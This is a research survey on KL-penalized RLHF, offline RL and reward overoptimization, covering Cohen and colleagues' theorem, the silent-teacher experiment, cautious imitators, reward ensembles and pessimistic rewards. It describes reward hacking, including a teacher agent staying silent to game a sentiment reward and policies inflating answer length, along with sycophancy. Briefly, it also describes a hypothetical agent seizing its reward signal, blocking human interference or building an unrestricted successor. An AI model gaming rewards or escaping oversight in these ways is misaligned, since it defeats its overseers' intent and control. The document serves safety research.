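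### Hidden causes behind logged decisions

In offline reinforcement learning, a log can be misleading even when the people in it acted well and every reward is correct. They may have acted on a factor that isn't in the log. If that factor also affected the outcome, it is a hidden confounder.

Suppose that half the patients in a hospital are severely ill. The doctors can see who they are, but the log doesn't say.

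| Patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Doctors give the drug to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Mildly ill | 95% | 90% | 10% |

The drug helps both sicker and healthier patients. But in the log, 63.5 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 85 percent of untreated ones, because the treated patients were sicker. Half the patients in the log were treated, so PEVI subtracts the same penalty from both options and withholds the drug from everyone. A larger log would reduce PEVI's uncertainty without changing this choice. Under PEVI's policy, survival falls to 65 percent, from about 74 percent under the doctors. Giving everyone the drug would have raised it to 77.5 percent.

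Imitating the log is safer but still does worse than the doctors did. A policy without access to severity can only copy how often they used the drug, which was half the time. If it gives the drug at random half the time, 71 percent of patients survive. When a policy lacks information the doctors used, staying close to the recorded behavior doesn't preserve the quality of their decisions.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues studied this problem in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), using records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. The task was to choose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They removed up to 14 factors from the data, such as age, weight and diagnosis, trained policies on what remained, and then used the removed factors to estimate how well each policy would perform.

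One method trains several models of the hidden factor that all fit the log, then lowers the estimated value of an action when the models disagree about it. In a sepsis simulation where the log left out whether patients had diabetes, this disagreement didn't shrink as the data grew, unlike ordinary uncertainty from a small sample.

| Factors removed | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | Behavior cloning | Their method |
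|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

CQL beat imitation when no factors were removed, but removing age alone erased that advantage. When all 14 factors were missing, the new penalty recovered about a third of what CQL lost. These scores are statistical estimates, since nobody treated patients with the policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) also reports that methods designed for hidden confounders did much better than ordinary ones in a sepsis simulator.

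These remedies need an assumption that can't be derived from the log. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) plans for the worst case over a set of ways the hidden factor might have influenced past decisions. The limits it places on that influence can't be tested with the data, so someone who knows how the doctors worked has to set them. Pace and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they can train only a few of the many models that would fit the log.

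### How far the damage goes and what designers can repair

One reply to these problems is that staying close limits the damage relative to the reference policy. Copying the reference was always an option, with no penalty, so the best penalized policy π must have at least as high a proxy return. If Δ is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, it follows that

J(π_ref, r) − J(π, r) ≤ J(π, Δ) − J(π_ref, Δ)

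The loss is at most the increase in collected error, and any error that both policies collect equally often cancels out. In the three-answer example at a β of 2, the bound is 0.31 and the actual loss is 0.17. A mistake that is already common also can't become many times more common. B can become at most 2.5 times as common, while C could become a thousand times as common. This is a good reason to stay close to the reference policy if it is already acceptable to use, but a weaker one if training was meant to correct its faults.

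Designers can also repair the reference policy by filtering B out of its data and retraining it. A's reference probability then rises to 99.8 percent and C's to 0.17 percent. At a β of 2, the trained policy's true return is now 0.87 instead of 0.42. At a β of 1, it is only 0.08, because some of the probability that B had goes to C, which reaches 8.3 percent. The filtered reference still needs a fairly strong penalty, but a strong penalty now does little harm because the behavior it preserves is good.

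Filtering requires someone to recognize B as a mistake, as when engineers delete unsafe data before offline training. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of work from the earliest stages of language model training. In all three families, the four datasets that most strongly triggered the sycophancy pattern were fine-tuning datasets, and datasets built around personas tended to score high. The researchers did not retrain a model without these datasets, so nobody knows how much sycophancy removing them would prevent.

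Someone who can recognize a mistake can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction for agreement that keeps training from making agreement more common, which is β · log(m₁/m₀) whenever that is positive. In the example with β at 1, this deduction lowers B's proxy reward by 0.91 and returns B to its reference rate of 39.9 percent. C rises from 3.1 to 5.0 percent because the deduction doesn't apply to it. A larger deduction would push B below the reference rate. But any deduction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training.

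To fix an omission, engineers could add examples of answer D to the fine-tuning data, which would raise its reference probability directly. Replacing the reference with a copy of the trained policy is easier, but it also carries over whatever the proxy got wrong. In the example, two rounds of training at a β of 2 are equivalent to one at a β of 1, so replacing the reference and training again raises the probability of B from 52.0 to 62.4 percent.

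## Imitated reference policies in unfamiliar situations

Even when people behave well, a language model's reference policy only predicts what they would write, and the KL penalty measures distance from that prediction rather than from their actual behavior. The difference is usually small where training data are plentiful. In an unfamiliar situation, the prediction is a guess, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable optimizer can exploit it.

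### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third but far from each other. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always shows tails, and an imitator shows heads 1 percent of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A trained policy that copies the imitator has a divergence of zero from it. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes shows heads and she never does.

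Training an imitator only makes KL(person‖imitator) small. The imitator must give enough probability to everything the person does, but giving 1 percent to something she never does barely raises its training loss. If the KL penalty is weak, reinforcement learning can make that action common even when the proxy reward overrates it only slightly.

The divergence in the other direction, KL(imitator‖person), can also shrink as data accumulate. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds it for an imitator that mixes what it learned from the log with a fixed distribution over actions. In a state with N visits and |A| possible actions, the fixed distribution gets a weight of |A|/(N + |A|). With four actions, that weight is 1 percent after 396 visits and 100 percent in a state with no visits. The bound holds only if the person has some chance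 of taking every action that the fixed distribution includes, so it doesn't cover the coin.

### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for strange behavior

To study unfamiliar situations, Cohen and colleagues assume an ideal imitator, ξ. It considers every program that could describe how people act. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator then adjusts each weight according to how well the program has predicted people's actions, and averages the programs' predictions, using these weights, to predict the next action. This is Solomonoff induction, a standard model of ideal prediction that no computer can run exactly.

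Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any score below the highest that the agent could expect from here on. The theorem says that some policy π scores above v and has a small divergence from the imitator. In bits, the proof gives

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

One bit is 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm units in the earlier examples. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the proxy reward over the agent's whole life, and h is the history so far. The third term covers a number that sets how good a policy the program searches for, and d is a constant for the fixed parts of the code. The bound holds no matter how careful the people were.

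The proof builds a large family of programs that the data can't rule out:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a partner that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on follows a policy that scores above v.
2. The partner needs extra code only to recognize E, compute the proxy and search for the policy. Call the extra length Δ. The partner's starting weight is then at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
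3. Because E had never happened before, the original and its partner made identical predictions about all the data. The data therefore leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
4. Every program has a partner, so the partners together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. After E, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it.
5. The log-ratio between π and the imitator is therefore never above Δ bits, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

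If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign a probability of about one in a million to people suddenly pursuing the proxy after E, so an imitator acting alone would hardly ever do this. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that advanced imitators would by themselves threaten human extinction. The danger here comes from reinforcement learning, which can raise that probability to near certainty with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 13.9 nats.

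Most of the agent's divergence from the imitator comes from the switch to the new behavior. After the switch, the imitator has observed the new behavior and predicts more of it, so continuing adds little divergence. Before the switch, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence and leaves the full allowance for later. This does not depend on heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, since the theorem assumes a proxy between 0 and 1.

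More training data doesn't affect the third step of the proof. It only means that the simplest events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes a longer description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, an agent could wait until its step count reaches the next power of ten. After a million steps, it needs the exponent 7, which takes three binary digits. After a billion steps, it needs the exponent 10, which takes four, so a thousand times as much data adds about one bit to the description.

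The general result matters less for an agent with a limited lifetime, because the simplest event that has not yet happened may be extremely far in the future. But Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Changing the measure of distance could make the problem worse or better. Total variation distance measures how much probability moves, so moving 1 percent adds the same distance whether the action that gains it was common or very rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the optimizer raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy, even if the reference is the trusted person herself. A χ² penalty should discourage the switch much better than KL, as it does with other rare actions.

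### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in the version that only predicts text. The agent plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral writes the student's lines and also serves as the reference policy for the teacher's. A small classifier scores how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent gets that score as its reward. Each transcript is 256 tokens long.

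The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never got started. They then built a policy that can't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per transcript. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to do something in every transcript that the reference policy does in about one out of 22,000.

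The trained teachers tended to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Every reply earns a reward and empty turns take up little space, so staying silent produced a high total reward. The teacher with a budget of 20 nats also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the teacher stayed silent less reliably. Both teachers used much of their budget in the first few replies, similar to the policy in the proof, which uses its budget at the start.

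The researchers then doubled the transcript length without raising the budget, which halves the KL available per token. The teacher's empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although less KL per token might be expected to make its behavior more normal. A low average KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy still resembles its reference.

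GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of repeated silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They conclude that a good predictor leaves some probability on simple behavior that people wouldn't show, and that reinforcement learning increases that probability. They don't claim to have confirmed the theorem. In the theorem, the new behavior has a short description because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence is simple regardless of the reward. They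 also say both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to show the full effect, and they call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliarity itself, because every episode began with the same transcript and it did not compare familiar situations with new ones. The trained part of the teacher was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and a network that small may tend toward simple behavior regardless of what the reference policy allows.

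### How far the assumptions hold

No neural network weighs every possible program, as Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a failure there should worry anyone whose networks are getting closer to it. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't establish how heavily any particular behavior would be penalized under a real model, because a network might give a strange action far less or far more probability than the ideal imitator does.

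The theorem's bound is also too large to show that 10 or 20 nats would be enough for a near-optimal policy, since a program of only 100 characters takes 800 bits, or about 550 nats. Whether 550 nats is a lot depends on how long the agent runs. At a β of 0.05, the one-time penalty is about 28. An agent that gains an extra 0.1 of reward per step by switching makes up for this in about 280 steps. A chatbot that starts afresh with each question, and can get a reward of at most 1 per answer, would never make up for it. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for models that give single answers.

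Finally, Cohen and colleagues assume that a near-maximal proxy reward means unacceptable behavior. Their main case is an agent that could secure the highest reward forever only by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. But if the proxy reliably checks a mathematical proof, a policy that scores near the maximum may be exactly what the designers want. The agent must also be able to find such a policy. The theorem shows that one exists within the budget, so a perfect optimizer would score at least as high on the proxy, but ordinary training may not find one.

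### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps the KL penalty and changes the imitator. They take the new one from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It acts by itself only as far as its leading models of the person agree:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
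2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the person to choose.

Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator picks A with probability 0.4, picks B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

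If the correct model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the KL divergence, so for every policy π

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person)

A policy that stays within its budget relative to this imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the person. This fixes the coin example, because as long as the imitator keeps the model that never shows heads, it gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the penalty for heads infinite.

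The correct model stays among those kept forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, requests for help become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy such a bound and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

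In their toy example, the imitator chooses restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the choices no longer look like the usual agent's. The imitator has about half a million candidate models, and α is 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, roughly three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on requests for help is about 10^50. The method can do much better than its guarantee, which is too loose for planning how much human help an imitator will need.

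The correct model must also be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for human behavior, and α must be well below an unknown starting weight. Lowering α to be safe makes the bound on requests grow with the cube of 1/α. The imitator also copies people's common faults without asking, because all the leading models predict them.

An optimizer that uses this imitator as its reference must be allowed to decline to act. If the leading models agree on only 70 percent of the probability, any policy that always acts diverges from the imitator by at least 0.36 nats, and if they agree on none of it, the divergence is infinite. The limit on help requests was proved for an imitator acting alone, so an optimizer that heads for new situations may need help more often.

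The larger obstacle is that when Cohen and colleagues proposed the remedy, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation, so they couldn't test it. An ensemble of models might stand in for the leading ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

In a comment on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that judgments of outcomes extend further than examples of behavior, since a person could recognize a cure for malaria without being able to develop one. The paper partly concedes this, since it aims for performance somewhat above human level rather than the best possible. A commenter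 also suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, because a transcript full of silence would look odd in summary. That seems worth trying, though the commenter noted that an odd summary may not be improbable.

The same caution can apply to predictions of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging an action by a theory that is plausible and pessimistic about it. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 predicts a 1 percent chance of harm, and one with a weight of 0.1 predicts 50 percent. The weighted average is 5.9 percent, but their method uses 50 percent, the prediction of the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. If the true theory is among the candidates, then with enough independent data the method's estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

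### Lowering values instead of probabilities

Count-based pessimism and ordinary imitation respond to missing data in opposite ways. Suppose nobody has visited a state with four available actions. Pessimistic value iteration gives all four the lowest possible value, which discourages the agent from going there. An imitator that falls back on an even distribution gives each action a probability of 25 percent. A policy that always chooses the most dangerous action then diverges from the imitator by only log 4, or 1.39 nats, for a penalty of 0.07 at a β of 0.05. The imitator that asks for help lowers the probabilities of unfamiliar actions, much as pessimistic value iteration lowers their values. It also lets the agent ask for help if it reaches the state anyway, whereas four equally low values don't indicate which action to take.

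The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action.

The proof uses much the same trick as the theorem about imitators. For any event that has never happened, some programs predict everything so far correctly but also predict a reward of −L forever once the event occurs, and the data can't rule them out. The weight left on these programs lowers the expected value of unfamiliar events, whereas leftover weight in the imitation theorem kept the penalty for strange behavior small. If the programs hold a millionth of the total weight, an L of 2 million is enough to bring the expected value down to about −1 and make the agent hand control to the mentor.

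Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, so a given L protects less against harms that are complicated to describe. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, which lets the agent learn from them. The agent eventually performs about as well as the best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

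This agent can't be computed either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve something that no mentor could. They also warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

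## Constraining the policy compared with making the reward pessimistic

Designers who distrust a reward model can keep the policy near its reference or lower the scores of answers that the reward model may have overrated. Since 2023, several groups have compared these approaches on the same language tasks. A pessimistic reward can let the policy move much further from the reference without getting worse, but only if the training program can identify which scores are doubtful.

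### Ensembles of reward models

One way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and check where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree at least that much.

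Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If the scores for an answer are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the average is 1 and the minimum is −3. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the average gives −1.

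With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples, even with flipped labels. The plain average overoptimized when labels were flipped, because one very high score can pull it up.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it, with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and that much stronger penalty lowered the final gold score considerably. In this setting, then, the pessimistic reward prevented most of the overoptimization, and a weak KL penalty was enough to prevent the rest.

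The flipped labels were random, however, so they didn't favor any particular kind of answer, whereas human errors often do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for Reddit summaries and assistant answers, along with a third task that rewarded factual accuracy. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size.

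These models performed almost identically on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the summary comparisons averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both preference tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

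Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles with shared pretraining, and both did better than single models. Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five models with shared pretraining, so their results may understate what a more varied ensemble can do. Pretraining five models takes a lot of computation, though. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even fine-tuned ensembles need extra memory and computation, and aims to measure uncertainty with one reward model.

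Even the varied ensembles missed some flaws because their members shared the same errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the minimum of the members' scores generally did worse than using the average, the median, or the average minus one standard deviation.

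### Separate strengths for the two hedges

The rules for combining scores are all versions of one formula, which Hahami and colleagues derive from their adversary that shifts weight toward lower scores at a cost. If τ is the strength of that cost, the adversary leaves the answer with a score of

r̃ = −τ · log( average of exp(−rᵢ/τ) )

where the average covers the ensemble's scores rᵢ. When τ is very large, the adversary can hardly change the weights, and r̃ is the plain average. When τ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ is the minimum. The variance rule, with a weight of 1/(2τ), is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. For the five scores above, it is accurate only when τ is large:

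| τ | Exact r̃ | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a value far below any score in the ensemble, which no set of weights could justify.

The policy then trains on r̃ minus the usual KL penalty, so the designer can set the distrust of scores on which the reward models disagree (τ) separately from the strength of the KL penalty (β). Hahami and colleagues' simplified version sets τ equal to β, so lowering β to give the policy more freedom also makes every uncertain score more pessimistic.

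At the β of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the tied version would set the variance weight to 50, whereas they used 0.1 in one analysis of their reinforcement learning runs. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty. Such mismatches are likely in small ensembles. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent, even if the scores are normally distributed. This is a good reason to tune the two strengths separately.

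### Why pessimistic scores need a baseline

Human comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the members of an ensemble need a common zero point, as do the members of an ambiguity set. Eisenstein and colleagues set one by adding a small training term that pushes the two rewards in each compared pair to sum to zero.

Subtracting the score of a baseline answer also works if the data cover the baseline well. Suppose many comparisons show that answer A is better than B by 1, but no comparison includes C, whose reward could be anywhere from 5 below A's to 5 above it. With A as the baseline, the worst-case scores are 0 for A, −1 for B and −5 for C, so the maximin policy picks A. With C as the baseline, they are −5 for A, −6 for B and 0 for C, so it picks C, even though the data contain no information about C.

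With a suitable baseline, pessimism about rewards can turn into imitation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) presents the loss for imitating example answers as a hidden form of worst-case planning. The argument starts from this objective:

max over π of min over r of [ J(π, r) − J(π_b, r) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + w · L(r) ]

Here π_b is the baseline policy, L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the comparisons, and w sets how closely r has to fit them. The adversary looks for a reward under which π does poorly compared with the baseline but which still fits the comparisons. If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the solution uses the same algebra as direct preference optimization (DPO). For a fixed r, the best policy π_r has a penalized return equal to the average of β · log Z(x), and subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels this term. Apart from a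 constant, this leaves −β times the average of log π_r(y|x) over the baseline's answers, plus w · L(r).

The last part, L(r), is the DPO loss, because r is now written in terms of the policy. The other part is the ordinary imitation loss, which is large when the policy stops giving the baseline's answers. So maximin over rewards also penalizes departures from observed behavior, though it measures the distance in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty.

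Other methods also build the worst case into DPO. Ahmed, Wang and Wang show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model can produce the best policy for the worst reward in a set that depends on the data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor answers on which the policies agree. For problems small enough to list every answer, their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy well, as does the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration.

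### Training the reward model against an optimizer

An ensemble can only lower a score when its members happen to disagree. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) instead searches for answers that the reward model may have overrated and lowers their scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a prompt from a fine-tuned language model, and keep the one with the highest score.
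2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy.
3. In the same update, penalize the reward model for mispredicting the human comparisons.

If the comparisons strongly support a high score for an answer, lowering it makes the reward model's predictions worse, so the score stays high, but it can fall freely if the comparisons provide little evidence about the answer. Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy has to be retrained whenever the reward model changes. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because picking the highest-scoring sample is already the best response to the current reward model among policies that choose from the same samples.

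Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with about a billion parameters. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, on the ordinary reward and on the pessimistic one. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged each summary against one written by a person.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
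|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to terrible summaries, while the pessimistic reward led to the highest win rate in the table. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward was more than 100 nats from the reference, so a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean that a policy is exploiting errors in the reward. But its advantage over the ordinary reward with a KL penalty was only 0.6 percentage points, with no error bars. The result is stronger evidence that a pessimistic reward can replace the penalty than that it produces better summaries.

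The other baselines were DPO, DPO with the added imitation loss, χ² preference optimization (χPO), and best-of-n sampling on the ordinary reward. Against human summaries, DPO won 38.8 percent of comparisons and DPO with the imitation loss won 34.0 percent, so adding the loss didn't improve results here, despite the theoretical case for it. In direct comparisons, the policy trained with PET and no KL penalty won 50.1 to 72.0 percent of the time, depending on the opponent.

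PET had a clearer lead on a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone. The sentiment model that scored the continuations had also labeled the training comparisons, so its score was the true reward. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

The theory behind PET doesn't cover its most striking result, which came from PPO. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling on the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-n sampling on any other reward, provided that the data cover the competing policy and the true reward is among the candidates. Best-of-64 sampling moves a policy at most 3.2 nats from the model that supplies the samples. PPO moved it 114 nats, probably to answers that the adversarial step had never sampled. The method worked on these tasks, but a stronger optimizer could still find an overrated answer that would almost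 never appear among 64 samples.

Adding a KL penalty when training on the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, whereas a small penalty helped Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Their reward models stayed fixed, so training could push the policy toward answers that all five overrated, and the penalty limited this. PET had already lowered the scores of many such answers. Xu and colleagues report only one run with both the penalty and the pessimistic reward, so a weaker penalty might not have done any harm.

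### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

A reward function assigns each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a preference function, which gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The policy plays against an opponent policy, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the opponent's. An adversary chooses the preference function from all those that fit the comparison data nearly as well as the best one.

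This game has the same problem as a poorly covered baseline. Suppose people always prefer A to B, and no data include C. If the policy always gives A, the opponent can play C, and the adversary can choose a preference function under which C always wins. If the policy always gives C, the opponent plays A and the adversary makes A win. The policy's best defense is to give A half the time and C half the time, even though nobody has compared C with anything.

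Gupta and colleagues avoid this by restricting the opponent to answers that the data cover well. The policy then always gives A in the example. In general, they prove that people prefer the resulting policy to any covered policy with a probability of at least

½ − 2 · √(C · ε)

where C is a limit on how poorly the data may cover the policies and ε is how much the remaining preference functions can disagree on the data. The bound is useful only when the disagreement is very small. If C is 4 and ε is 0.01, it guarantees a probability of just 10 percent.

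Their practical algorithm, P3O, alternates between two updates. The first raises the policy's chance of beating a running average of its earlier versions. The second changes the preference model to lower that chance, with a penalty for departing from the original preference model's predictions on familiar answers. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model. Both algorithms keep a KL penalty on the policy but rely on it less than the baselines do.

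The researchers used a 770-million-parameter policy for summaries and an 8-billion-parameter policy for assistant answers. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm), and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. The researchers tuned each method and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the answers. The table shows how often P3O and PRPO won.

| Opponent | P3O, summaries | PRPO, summaries | P3O, assistant | PRPO, assistant |
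|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 58% | 54% | 46% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 58% | 33% | 24% |

The pessimistic methods did better on summaries, but Nash-EMA clearly beat them on assistant answers. Its answers were 40 to 50 percent longer than theirs, and more than half were lists. When the judge was told to consider conciseness as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. The winner on this task therefore depended on whether the judge favored longer answers, as the preference model did.

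The policy trained with REINFORCE also produced overlong summaries, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy was lower than that of P3O or PRPO. This is possible because long summaries aren't rare under the reference policy. If its summary lengths were normally distributed, raising the average by one standard deviation would add only 0.5 nats to the KL divergence.

However, Gupta and colleagues turned off the explicit restriction on the opponent in these language model experiments because the reference policy already resembled the data. They tested the restriction only in small problems with three possible answers, where it was a good default when one answer was both rare in the data and disliked.

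### Penalizing only unsupported tokens

A KL penalty discourages every change in probability, including a shift from one familiar answer to another. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) penalizes only tokens that the reward model's training data would not contain in that position. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict each next token in them. These predictions serve as the behavior policy, and a token has support if this policy gives it a probability above zero.

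When BSPO estimates values, it gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their usual values. This doesn't change how the proxy reward ranks policies that use only supported tokens, so BSPO searches for the best of those policies under the proxy. Li and colleagues derived the same problem for very pessimistic offline methods. If training raises the probability of a supported token from 0.2 to 0.9, BSPO adds no penalty for the change, whereas a KL penalty includes a log-ratio of 1.5 for that token.

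To check whether support indicates when a reward model is reliable, the researchers paired answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning with answers from the initial model. They used a larger gold model to label the better answer in each pair. The proxy reward model's choice matched these labels on 75.9 percent of pairs when the trained model's answers contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.1 percent otherwise, not much better than chance.

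They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxy reward models of three sizes. At every size, the gold score kept rising under BSPO and ended higher than under any other method. For most of the baselines, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, the gold score peaked and then declined. At several strengths of KL penalty, the gold score rose reliably only while the policy was near its starting point, whereas BSPO moved the policy further without overoptimizing. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) describes a similar contrast. With its limit on actions, the learned and true rewards moved together during training, but under a KL penalty they sometimes moved in opposite directions.

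BSPO does not address the proxy reward model's mistakes on familiar text. The proxy was wrong about nearly one in four pairs even when the new answers had full support, and Dai and colleagues say their method assumes a well-trained reward model. They also note that a new kind of prompt may have no familiar answers.

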